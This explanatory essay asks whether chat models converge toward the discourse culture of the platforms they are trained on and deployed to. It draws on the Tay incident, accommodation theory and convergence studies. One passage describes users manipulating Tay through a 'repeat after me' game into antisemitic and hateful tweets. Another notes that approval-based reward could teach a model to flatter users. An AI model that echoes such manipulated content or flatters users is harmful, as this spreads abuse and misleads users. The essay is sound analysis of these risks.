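# How a Platform's Discourse Culture Shapes the Persona of a Model Trained and Deployed There

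## Background: how a platform can reach a model's persona

A chatbot on a social platform may have learned to write partly from that platform's posts. Its developer may have tuned it to please the platform's users, and each public reply depends partly on the thread above it. In March 2016, before today's language models existed, Microsoft faced the question of whether such influences make a chatbot talk and judge as the platform's users do.

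### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter (now X). Tay had the profile of an American woman aged 18 to 24, told jokes, commented on selfies and wrote in slang and emojis. Microsoft had built it on the technology of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had 20 million registered users. Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and writing by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler, calling the moon landings a hoax and swearing about Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassers. Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, count more than 93,000 tweets in all.

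Many of Tay's worst tweets came from users playing "repeat after me" with it, and a program can echo a sentence on command without learning anything from it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark and failed, then got one through this game. The same article still gave the popular explanation, that Twitter's users had taught Tay to talk this way, and supported it with a remark the Microsoft researcher Kati London made before the launch: "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

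Not all of Tay's offensive replies were echoes. It told a user who asked about the Holocaust that it "was made up". The blogger Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, blamed the training data for such replies. One reply that looked witty duplicated a response from a month earlier, and Smerity judged that most of the tweets that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near-exact repeats of old ones. On this account, Tay was toxic before launch and may have done no live learning. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) noted that the company did not disclose what the vulnerability was. Outsiders could not determine the cause without the code and the logs.

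Neff and Nagy attribute Tay's collapse to organised users and "a platform-specific culture", because the chatbot XiaoIce, which ran on functionally similar code, had behaved well on Chinese networks. The comparison is suggestive but weak, since the two chatbots differed in language, users and almost certainly training text, and the Chinese networks were less public. Neff and Nagy also set out to study how people perceived Tay, from a sample of 1,000 tweets about it, and say that explaining why it became antisocial was not their goal. Much of the organising happened on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, so the culture involved may not have been only that of the platform where Tay was deployed.

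A chatbot could produce the same sentence because its training data included old tweets, because it learned from users while deployed, or because a command made it repeat the last message. Each of these causes would need a different fix. Telling them apart in a present-day system takes some knowledge of how developers build one.

### How a chat model is made

A chat model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next in books, code, news articles and forum conversations. The result is called a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that to predict the next post in a forum thread, the model has to represent the goals, writing styles and personalities of the people posting.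 They call the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas. A base model can simulate a great many personas, none of which is its own. Given the opening of a furious argument, for example, it will tend to continue in the same tone.

A base model can work as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue and puts examples of helpful conversation before it. One early prompt used fourteen examples. Developers now also update the model's weights after pretraining, a stage they call post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model trained on human feedback, and training against a written specification of the desired character. After post-training, "persona" usually means the assistant character that answers by default.

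Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model already learned in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some of the better evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They prompted a model to write rudely, then politely, and subtracted its average internal activations in the polite case from those in the rude case. The difference is a direction called a "persona vector", and adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the output ruder. They did the same for evil, sycophancy and humour. In OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, usable directions first appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not removed the mechanism for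 rudeness. These results don't show how rude the assistant is without steering.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed and only the context varies. The context is everything the model is given when it answers: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and anything the surrounding software has fetched, such as search results. The model assigns a probability *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *c*) to each possible reply *y*, where θ is the weights, which training changes, and *c* is the context, which a thread full of insults would change.

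*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends still has a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. Similarly, a model that swears in a joke thread and writes politely to a bank's customers may have only one persona. A model's persona is the stable pattern of tone, traits and expressed values across its conversations, so a single post is not enough to establish it.

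### What a discourse culture is

A discourse culture is the set of habits and norms of talk on a platform, including its register, humour, level of hostility, and what users reward or object to. On a technical help forum, for example, regulars expect a question to include a version number and an error message, answer tersely, and treat a correction as a service. They put down people who did not search first. In a political reply thread, replies are short and often aimed at onlookers rather than the person addressed. A good insult can earn more approval than a good source, and conceding a point looks like losing. Both places can be unfriendly, but a newcomer who followed the norms of one in the other would stand out.

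Models pick up such differences readily. Smerity describes an older experiment in which Google researchers trained a conversational model on different bodies of text. The version trained on IT help-desk logs kept asking which operating system the user had, and continued to talk about Windows after the user answered Linux. Another version was trained on film and television subtitles, and when someone asked it what is immoral, it replied "the fact that you have a child". Smerity commented that the model was essentially generating film quotes at random. Other chatbots' apparent opinions may also be products of their training text.

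One platform can have many cultures. On X, programmers share fixes while partisans insult each other, so any reference to "the platform's culture" always needs to specify which users, threads and years it covers.

### The routes of influence

Platform text can enter **pretraining**, mixed in with the rest of the web. Any effect it has is lasting, because it is stored in the weights and carries into every later conversation. Minder and colleagues show that pretraining text can shape the finished assistant's values. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents, either throughout pretraining or only in its final stage. Assistants that saw the reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. Those that saw them only in the final stage favoured learning and creativity, as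 did models that saw none, but the late reflections were enough to make them resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). The benefits shrank when post-training did not match the inserted persona. The reflections came from a generator following a written constitution, so they were far more consistent than forum posts, and the result is best read as an upper bound on what scattered posts might do.

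A developer can also **fine-tune** an existing model on posts. When this is plain next-word training on a large body of platform text, it is called continued pretraining. Either way, the change is lasting and takes much less text than pretraining. The text does not have to be about the assistant, or about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant took on the characters' traits, down to quirks such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The transfer may well be weaker with a platform's posts, because they come from thousands of people who do not share a quirk. Tay's live learning, if it happened, would be a hurried and unsupervised form of fine-tuning.

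**Approval** also changes the model's weights, but it doesn't require any platform text in the training data. Users like, upvote or rate the model's replies, and the developer uses those signals as a reward, so training makes well-received kinds of reply more probable. If the audience enjoys mockery, the model will tend to produce more of it.

The remaining route is **context**, meaning the system prompt, the thread and the search results present when the model answers. Context alone produces situational adaptation, which ends when the context does. This can look identical to a lasting change in the model's behavior, and partly so in its internals. Marks and colleagues cite work in which training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation all moved the same internal directions for traits such as sycophancy. An observer can distinguish the two by starting a new conversation with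 none of the platform's material in it and checking whether the change remains.

That test does not always give a clear answer. A system prompt accompanies every conversation on the platform, so users may take its effects for the model's character, even though the developer could easily delete it. Training also changes how strongly a context affects a model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how far a persona in the prompt shifts a model's answers, before and after post-training. The average shift after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's, depending on the models compared. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning amplified the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but shrank the contrasts for gender in all three tasks. Training can therefore make a model more sensitive to context in one respect and less in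 another. A situational effect can also become permanent if the replies a model posts in a hostile thread end up in its successor's training data.

### Style, traits and judgements

A platform might change a model's style, traits or judgements. Style includes length, slang and profanity. Traits are dispositions such as hostility or agreeableness, and judgements are what the model says is true or right. Tay showed all three within a day. Its slang, which Microsoft had built in on purpose, was style. Its abuse of Quinn looks like a trait, and its claim about the moon landings was a judgement, at least in form.

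Some evidence suggests that a model's demeanour and its other traits can change separately. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites earlier findings that assigning a persona in the prompt increases variation in a model's demeanour while some traits stay the same across personas. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed their vectors through post-training, supervised fine-tuning weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness, which fits the courteous tone of the demonstrations. The effect for evil and sycophancy weakened later, when the developers trained the model on preferences between better and worse replies.

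*The Persona Selection Model*, by contrast, argues that a model infers a character from the replies it is trained on, so the assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would have written them. In one of its examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. If users who write in a certain slang also tend to share certain hatreds or beliefs, then training on the slang could also teach the model those hatreds or beliefs, without anyone having selected for them. It is unclear how often this happens. The crow-mentioning habit in *Story Imprinting* belongs to no recognisable type of person, so some transfer must work by a less meaningful association.

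Accommodation theory, the study of how people adjust their speech to one another, calls movement toward a partner's style convergence. For a model to have converged, it must have changed compared with the same model without the exposure, and the change must be toward this platform's habits in particular. Rudeness alone doesn't establish either condition. The public record doesn't show that Tay met either one, and reporters found it cheeky from its first hours. Grok, the chatbot built into X, drew a similar quick verdict when it posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. A better answer would specify whether models converge toward the platforms they learn from and work on in style, traits or judgements, and through which of the routes.

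## How people adapt their speech to each other and to online communities

Psychologists have studied convergence in people since 1973, and their concepts and several of their measures can be applied to chatbots. That year, the social psychologist Howard Giles argued that people adjust how they speak to suit whoever they are talking to. Linguists and psychologists of the time mostly treated such variation as noise in their data, according to *Language, Communication, and Intergroup Relations*, a volume in Giles's honour. Giles made it the subject of speech accommodation theory. In 1987 he and his colleagues renamed the theory communication accommodation theory, because by then it also covered gesture, gaze and other behaviour besides speech.

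### Convergence, divergence and the reasons for them

*Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) defines convergence as a speaker becoming more like their conversation partner, divergence as accentuating the differences, and maintenance as keeping the same style whatever the partner does. Suppose someone who normally writes in full sentences gets a message with no capitals or punctuation. Dropping a few capitals in reply would be convergence, turning stiffly formal would be divergence, and writing as usual would be maintenance.

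People can do more than one of these at once. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) describes French Canadian shoppers in 1970s Montreal who asked English-speaking shop assistants, in fluent English, to fetch someone who spoke French. The shoppers converged by speaking English, but their request kept the assistant at a distance. Measuring only the language they used would have missed the point of the exchange.

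Speakers can also adjust by the wrong amount. Overaccommodation means adjusting further than the partner wants, and underaccommodation means not adjusting far enough. For example, some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with whole groups of residents, regardless of their abilities. Residents who could manage on their own found it demeaning, so for them it was overaccommodation, but some frailer residents found it comforting.

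According to the theory, people converge mainly because they want approval. Giles based this on research suggesting that people tend to like those who resemble them. In one study, speakers who scored higher on a test of need for approval moved closer to their partner's loudness and pause lengths. *A new approach to the dynamics of speech*, an early article by Giles, describes another study, in which he and two colleagues telephoned 73 people about a supposed survey on literature. The more these people wanted another person's approval, the more that person's voice sounded to them like their own. This finding is about how people hear others, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

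Power also affects who converges toward whom. In role-played conversations at a bilingual workplace in Quebec, foremen converged more toward managers than toward workers. In Thailand, many people who make their living from tourism learn to speak tourists' languages well, while many tourists learn almost no Thai. Giles and colleagues concede that practical goals explain some convergence better than a wish to be liked.

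People also adjust their speech for efficiency, to make themselves understood. This usually leads to convergence, though a therapist may diverge by deliberately saying less so that a patient will say more. Giles offered another explanation for divergence, based on social identity theory, the study of how people draw self-esteem from the groups they belong to. People who value their group may emphasise its way of speaking when they talk to an outsider. Gallois and colleagues point out that if approval were the only motive, people who diverge would have to want to be disliked, or at least not care whether they were.

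People often converge toward a stereotype of how others talk. In one set of experiments, people of unequal status talked in pairs. The higher-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Both thought they were moving toward the other, but recordings showed them moving apart, because each had adjusted to an idea of how the other sort of person talks. A chatbot that has learned a caricature of a platform's users could make the same mistake.

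### The Welsh experiment

Bourhis and Giles published the classic experiment on divergence in 1977. Their participants were Welsh people who strongly valued being Welsh and were learning Welsh in a language laboratory. Only about 26 percent of people in Wales could speak it at the time. During a weekly session, the experimenters asked them to help with a survey on ways of learning a second language. Each participant sat in a booth and heard the questions in English from a man with a very English accent. After an emotionally neutral question, he arrogantly demanded to know why they were studying a "dying language with a dismal future".

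The participants spoke with broader Welsh accents when they answered him than when they answered the neutral question. Some added Welsh words and phrases. One woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated an obscene Welsh verb into the microphone. Even their answers to the neutral question had stressed that they were Welsh, but only in their content.

Because each participant answered both questions, the change cannot come from differences between speakers. But an insult makes people angry as well as aware of their group, and anger alone might thicken an accent. A similar experiment that Bourhis, Giles and others later ran with Flemish students in Belgium helps with this problem. When a French-speaking Belgian insulted the Flemish in English, about half the students switched to Flemish, but only if the investigator had emphasised both sides' group membership and the students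 knew from the start that the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up, the speaker switched to French for the insult, and nearly all the students answered in Flemish. So their reaction depended on how far the situation set one group against the other, as one would expect from the identity explanation.

### Adapting to a partner online

Until 2011, support for the theory came from laboratories and small samples, mostly of people talking in real time. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) tested it on 215,000 Twitter conversations between 2,200 pairs of users. The researchers picked fourteen categories of words that carry little information about the topic, including articles, negations and tentative words such as "maybe". They measured how often one user's replies to the other contained a given category,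 and whether that proportion rose when the tweet being answered contained it too. Friends often write alike already, but that similarity would not produce a rise, because the researchers compared each user's replies only with that user's other replies to the same person.

The proportion rose for every category except second-person pronouns such as "you". Users picked up tentative words more readily than words expressing certainty. A negative tweet raised the chance of a negative reply by 7 percentage points, while a positive tweet raised the chance of a positive reply by 4. Some of the effect may be due to length. A tweet counted as using a category if it had even one word from it, and long tweets contain more categories, so people who answer long tweets with long replies would seem to be converging in style.

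Convergence was often one-sided. With words expressing certainty, the less accommodating partner tended to move away from the other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues also expected lower-status users to adapt more, but follower counts and similar figures barely predicted who adapted to whom, with no correlation above 0.15. They regard these figures as poor measures of status.

*Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) offers a better test of status because it studies settings where everyone knows who ranks above whom. It analyzes 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors, some of whom were administrators who could delete pages and block users, and 50,389 exchanges from oral arguments before the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed the Justices' function words more than the Justices echoed theirs. Lawyers also adapted more to Justices who later voted against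 them than to those who voted for them. The paper suggests this is because speakers depend more on someone they still need to persuade.

Wikipedia editors adapted more to administrators than to others, as the theory predicted. But administrators adapted more than ordinary editors did, which seemed to contradict the theory, since they should have had less need to adapt. This happened because editors elect the administrators, and the people who win were unusually accommodating beforehand. When the researchers compared the same people before and after promotion, they found that the winners adapted less once they had power, while candidates who lost adapted more after their defeat.

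A chatbot that matches its users closely may likewise have had that tendency before it reached the platform. Rank has only a small effect on how much people echo each other. A classifier using only the differences in how much two people echoed each other could identify the higher-ranking one 70.4 percent of the time in court but only 57.7 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

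### Adapting to a community

Adapting to a community means changing how one writes to everyone there, including people one has never met. An editor might match each partner in turn and still not change in this way over a year. Giles and colleagues suspected that such longer-term shifts begin with everyday convergence between individuals. People may also converge toward a group's typical member. In an Australian study of immigrants and others, closeness to the nonverbal habits of a typical Anglo-Australian predicted observers' ratings much better than individual behaviours did.

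The best-known evidence from online communities is *No Country for Old Members*, a 2013 paper by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues on two beer-review sites. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, the paper found that new members first took on the community's language, including its latest innovations, but later stopped changing while the community's language kept changing. For instance, reviewers who had learned to label a beer's smell "aroma" tended to keep doing so after newcomers had switched to "S". *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the paper, puts the turning point at about a third of the way through a member's time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

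This life cycle does not seem to hold for everyone. *All Who Wander* (2015) followed people who posted in many communities and measured how far each post was from a statistical model of that community's posts in the same month. These people did not drift away over time in their use of very common words, and they kept getting closer when the measure also included content words. Users who were about to leave a community matched its language better than those who stayed.

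A community can also become more uniform without anyone changing how they write, if the people who fit in badly leave. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (2026) models online groups on this assumption and uses the Reddit forum r/MensRights as its test case. Researchers who compare a community's average style from year to year can easily mistake this kind of selection for convergence.

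Berdicevskis and Erbro (2023), in *You say tomato, I say the same*, avoid that mistake by following the same pairs of people over time. They also come closest to separating the influence of partners from that of the community. Their data come from Flashback, a Swedish discussion forum that about a quarter of the country's internet users had visited in the past year. They picked pairs who had interacted at least ten times within a year in each of two subforums, such as computers and culture. An interaction meant posting in the same thread within five days of each other, with no more than two posts in between. They compared these pairs with pairs who had never interacted.

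They then measured how differently the two people in each pair used the forum's 300 most common words before and after the period of contact. To keep shared topics from looking like shared style, they compared one person's posts in one subforum with the other person's posts in a different subforum. Pairs of strangers should grow more alike if members are converging on a community norm, and pairs who talk to each other should converge more than strangers do if members are also adapting to particular partners.

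Nine combinations of subforums had enough data. In four of them, pairs of users converged whether or not they had interacted, but those who had interacted converged more. For computers and culture, the average distance shrank by 0.058 among pairs who had interacted and by 0.032 among strangers. These changes are large, since two different users were typically about 0.13 apart. In another combination, home and sport, only the pairs who had interacted converged.

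The results for the other combinations are less clear. Two were inconclusive about whether contact mattered, and in one it made almost no difference. In the combination of sport and culture, strangers' language became slightly more similar, while the language of people who talked to each other became slightly less similar. This combination had 332 interacting pairs, far more than any other, so the result is hard to dismiss as noise from a small sample. The "strangers" may also have met elsewhere on the forum, which would hide some of the effect of contact. Berdicevskis and Erbro conclude only that interaction could be causing the convergence. Their evidence that people drift toward a shared norm is more consistent than their evidence that people adapt to their partners.

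People can adapt to a community quickly. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) cites a study in which Reddit users censored their own political talk depending on whether moderators who might remove hostile comments were present. These users were following a local norm, and may well have dropped it as soon as they went elsewhere. Adaptation to a community can therefore be situational or lasting, in chatbots as well as in people.

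### What the theory would predict for a model

A model can adapt to a partner through its context, and to a community through either its context or its training. But a deployed model normally doesn't learn a community's language gradually, as the beer reviewers did. Its lasting knowledge of the community comes from training before deployment or from an update between versions.

There is no evidence that a model needs approval as a person does, but a reward based on users' likes would also push it to match their style. Next-word prediction may have the same effect as a person's wish to communicate efficiently. A reply in the style of the thread is usually a more probable continuation than one in a different style, so the model will tend to match the thread even without a reward. The character that post-training gives the assistant takes the place of group identity. If that character is firm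 enough, the model should keep its style under pressure, which would look like maintenance.

With these substitutions, the theory makes some testable predictions. A model should converge most toward whoever controls its rewards. That may be a small, vocal group of users, but it should be the developer when users and the developer want different things. Since people converge toward stereotypes, a model may also exaggerate a platform's most recognisable habits, with more slang or sarcasm than its users use.

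When someone insults a group, the Welsh experiment suggests that members who value the group will make their speech less like that person's, whereas simple matching would produce an insult in return. A model might do either, because the text it learned from contains both responses. If a chatbot with a strongly national persona answered a foreigner's taunt by exaggerating its dialect, it could be reproducing how people write in such arguments, without having an identity of its own to defend.

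### Where the analogy strains

A person can seek approval from whoever they are talking to at the moment. The Wikipedia administrators adapted less within months of gaining power. Reward changes a model only during training, so a user's "like" has no effect on it afterwards unless the developer trains on it. A model that learned to flatter its users would keep doing so after their approval stopped affecting it, until someone retrained it.

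It is also less clear that a model has a style of its own. Convergence and maintenance are both defined relative to a speaker's usual way of talking. A finished assistant more or less has one, which is how it answers when the context contains nothing unusual. A base model has no such default, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has maintained its own style.

Listeners judge convergence partly by the motive they see behind it, and they bring expectations about machines to the conversation. The same casual joke may please a reader who thinks the writer is a person and irritate one who knows the writer is a chatbot. Giles and Gardikiotis ask whether robots could develop identities or shared norms that would lead them to accommodate one another, but do not answer the question.

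Some researchers would say that motives don't matter here, because people and machines can be compared by behaviour alone. Giles and Gardikiotis call a machine's adjustment to its user "an essentially accommodative process", and they note that the theory has already been applied to marmosets. The online studies also support this view. The researchers who studied Twitter assumed that accommodation is mostly unconscious, and they measured it from text without asking anyone about motives. Giles and colleagues admit that even in people, the evidence for the approval motive comes largely from listeners responding well to convergence. If researchers must infer people's motives from their behaviour, it seems unfair to require more evidence for a machine.

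This argument is right about measuring convergence. A researcher can tell from a model's output whether its function words or insults have moved toward a platform's, without deciding whether the model wants anything. Behaviour alone is much less useful for predicting when the convergence will stop or what would reverse it. Someone who is copying a group to be liked may stop once they feel secure or lose interest in the group. A chatbot will stop when it gets a different thread if the style came from its context, or when someone retrains it if the style came from its weights.

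## Whether chat models adapt to the person they are talking to

Most formulas for measuring convergence in chat models come from research on people. Most published results are based on two formulas, both simple enough to calculate by hand.

### Two ways to score convergence

Style matching compares how often two texts use some feature, such as negations. If *a* is the rate in one text and *b* the rate in the other, the score is

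1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a user's message has 6 negations per 100 words and the chatbot's reply has 4. The difference is 2 and the sum is 10, so the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A reply with only 1 negation per 100 words would score 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. The score is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one text uses the feature.

The style matching score stays the same when *a* and *b* are swapped, so it doesn't show who adapted to whom. Two strangers who both write plainly will also get a high score, so researchers compare the score with those from pairs of unrelated texts.

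The one-directional score measures how much likelier a reply is to contain a feature when the message it answers contains that feature:

P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 messages, 40 of which contain a negation. Its replies contain a negation in 50 cases, including 26 of the replies to those 40 messages. The score is 26/40 − 50/100 = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. A negative score would mean divergence. Reversing the roles gives a separate score for how far the user adapts to the chatbot. The Twitter researchers measured convergence between people in much the same way.

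The one-directional score measures only whether a feature is present, so it works poorly for long replies. If 95 percent of a chatbot's replies contain an article, its score for articles cannot be higher than 0.05, however closely it follows its users.

### Completing other people's conversations

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen open models continue two-person conversations as one of the speakers. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The conversations came from film scripts, interviews on the US radio network NPR, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues for English learners. The researchers gave each model at least five turns before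 its first reply and cut replies off at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words.

The replaced speaker's real line is available at every point and serves as a human baseline. For a random baseline, the researchers substituted a line from another conversation in the same collection. Averaged over nine classes of function words, the models scored higher than the random lines in 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection. Some margins were tiny. On the film scripts, one tuned Llama model scored 0.5235 and the random lines 0.5227. In 79 percent of combinations, the models also reused more of the other speaker's words than the human speakers had, and in 62.5 percent they matched the length of the preceding turn more closely than the humans had.

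The result for length is less reliable than the others. The paper's appendix lists the same sixteen length scores for the radio interviews as for the film scripts, which looks like a copying error. In the everyday dialogues, only two of the sixteen models matched length significantly better than people did.

Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models. In the everyday dialogues, the human speakers scored 0.538 for function-word matching and the random lines scored 0.505. The largest Gemma model scored 0.566 as a base model but only 0.493 after tuning, below the random lines. The exception was proper nouns, where the tuned models' overlap with the previous turn was 3.7 to 6.7 percent in the same dialogues, compared with about 1.5 percent for humans and 1.4 to 2.2 percent for base models.

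Some of these scores reflect a model's general habits more than any adaptation. Only 27 percent of the preceding lines contained a quantifier such as "some" or "many", so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will match most lines by default. In one dialogue, a customer said they would take ten flowers. The human florist offered to add "some baby's breath", while a base Llama model asked whether to deliver them and matched the customer better because it used no quantifier. Tuned models had the opposite problem with conjunctions. When a shop assistant pointed out the medicine shelf, a base Gemma model replied "Thank you". The tuned version went on to ask about a price in a sentence starting with "And", and this longer reply made it score as less convergent.

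Blevins and colleagues also compared each model's first reply with all five turns before it. On most measures, the reply was more like the earlier lines of the speaker the model had replaced than like the other speaker's lines. The human replies showed the same pattern. So a model in this position partly continues the style of the speaker it replaced. A chatbot's earlier replies in a thread could affect its later ones in the same way.

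Tuned models also tend to write more, and longer replies can create an appearance of convergence. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) reanalysed the grammar of the everyday dialogues, breaking each turn into rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and counting how many recurred in the reply. Tuned models repeated 19 to 26 percent of the rules, compared with 14 to 17 percent for base models. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that tuning reduces convergence.

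The replies of tuned models contained more grammatical structure, though, so they overlapped more with any text, including turns from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, a tuned model's odds of reusing a given rule were about 40 percent lower than a base model's. With the same adjustment, all eight base models reused more grammar than the human speakers did, while three of the eight tuned models were indistinguishable from the human speakers. Instruction tuning therefore seems to weaken convergence in grammar, although it appears to strengthen it in a raw count.

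### Real conversations with ChatGPT

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examines conversations with a deployed chatbot, rather than having a model continue someone else's dialogue. It uses WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The study sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and calculated the one-directional score for both the user and ChatGPT. It also scored two collections of English conversations between people, the everyday dialogues mentioned earlier and technical-support chats among users of the Ubuntu operating system.

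| Who is replying | Function words | Frequent nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for help in Ubuntu chats | .022 | .104 |

The figures for ChatGPT and its users are for English. ChatGPT's function-word score of .068 means that its reply was on average 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to contain a class of word the user had just used. That is about twice the score for users, who adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. The gap was widest in Italian, at .135 against .052, but the Italian dictionary covered only five of the nine word classes, and a very high score for quantifiers pulled up the average.

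Much of the large effect in the noun scores could come from topic. The hundred English nouns in the study include "code", "error", "character" and "game". Suppose 20 out of 100 exchanges are about programming, and both sides use the word "code" in all 20 and in none of the others. The chatbot's score for "code" would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, even if it had never adapted its vocabulary to anyone. Blevins tried to reduce this problem by keeping only nouns that have at least one synonym, so that the speaker had a choice of words, but a chatbot explaining an error message can hardly avoid the word "error".

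People in the Ubuntu chats also discuss shared technical topics but scored only .104, so topic alone doesn't explain ChatGPT's .442. Length may explain more of the difference. The English ChatGPT and Ubuntu samples have the same number of conversations and the same average number of turns, but the ChatGPT logs contain 12.8 million tokens and the Ubuntu chats 1.2 million. A reply of several hundred words has much more room to repeat a user's noun than a single line in a support channel.

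Function words are better evidence because they depend less on topic. ChatGPT's highest score was for negations, at .213, compared with .081 for users and almost zero in both collections of human conversations. Some of this may be ChatGPT restating the question, since someone who asks why a program doesn't run will probably get an answer about why it doesn't run. The scores for prepositions were only .022 for ChatGPT and .018 for users, but nearly every long reply contains a preposition, so the score has little room to rise. The logs are good evidence that ChatGPT followed its users' wording more than users followed ChatGPT's, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much more.

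The logs are also old. They come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations behind current models, and from a single developer.

### Whether adaptation grows during a conversation

Blevins found no steady rise in adaptation over the course of a conversation. Such a rise would make long conversations matter much more than short ones. The study fitted trend lines to the function-word and noun scores of users and ChatGPT in each language, and only 10 of the 32 trends were statistically significant, some rising and others falling. In Russian, for example, both adapted slightly more on function words as conversations went on, while in Portuguese both adapted slightly less.

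Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 English conversations with a newer model, GPT-4o, each at least five exchanges long. They measured how similar the mix of function words in each reply was to that of the message it answered, and to that of a random message from another conversation. The difference between the two similarities shows how far the model had adapted to that particular user. GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply, where the difference was .171. The difference then dropped to about .068 and stayed there for the next ten replies. (The .068 from the earlier logs is on a different scale.)

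Users' similarity to GPT-4o was lower on average, at .037, but it grew by about .004 with each turn. The growth came entirely from "I" and "you" words. It may not be a response to the model, because people also used "I" less and less in recorded telephone calls with other people. GPT-4o rarely uses "I", so anyone who uses the word less becomes more similar to it.

Topic also affects these figures, because Chen and colleagues did not match the random messages by topic. The users' similarity to GPT-4o was .055 in conversations about coding and .018 in the large miscellaneous group. Chen and colleagues also suggest that hidden system prompts or memory settings may have increased the match in the first reply.

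Gradual adaptation does appear when two models talk to each other. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, created seventeen agents from GPT-4o, gave each one a different way of using language, and paired them up to discuss what makes a day a good day. Every conversation had the same topic, which removed one of the main problems with the ChatGPT logs. A grammar rule that one agent used in the second half of a conversation was more likely to have appeared in its partner's first half than in the first half of an unrelated conversation. The effect was almost as large as in recorded telephone calls between people (0.198 against 0.228 in the same kind of statistical model). The researchers then compared one pair's grammar every 200 words in 506 usable conversations. The two agents' grammar became steadily more alike,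 with the biggest change near the start.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Suppose one speaker uses 10 hedging words per 100 and the other uses none, and each closes a tenth of the gap on every turn. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, then to about 5.1. Their rate of adaptation is constant, so a measure of turn-by-turn adaptation stays flat while a measure of overall similarity rises. Blevins makes a similar point about the users' growing similarity to GPT-4o.

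The situations also differed. The researchers designed the paired agents to start far apart, and both were models, so each adapted to a partner that was also adapting. A person with a coding question mostly keeps writing the same way, so the chatbot has little left to adjust to after its first reply.

The gradual curve may also have appeared because the assigned styles faded as the conversations got longer, leaving both agents closer to GPT-4o's ordinary way of writing. The agents would then become more alike even if neither was responding to the other. The experiment with 506 conversations followed only one pair and had no control pair, so it can't rule this out. The experiment with seventeen agents is stronger evidence of adaptation because it included a comparison with unrelated conversations, which fading would also affect.

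*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found little gradual adaptation with real users. The study divided conversations into eight phases and measured how complex each side's sentences were, for example by how deeply their parts were nested. When people talked to each other, their sentences generally became more similar in complexity. Conversations with chatbots, which were older models, showed no significant convergence on any single measure, although there was a pattern in a statistic that combined them.

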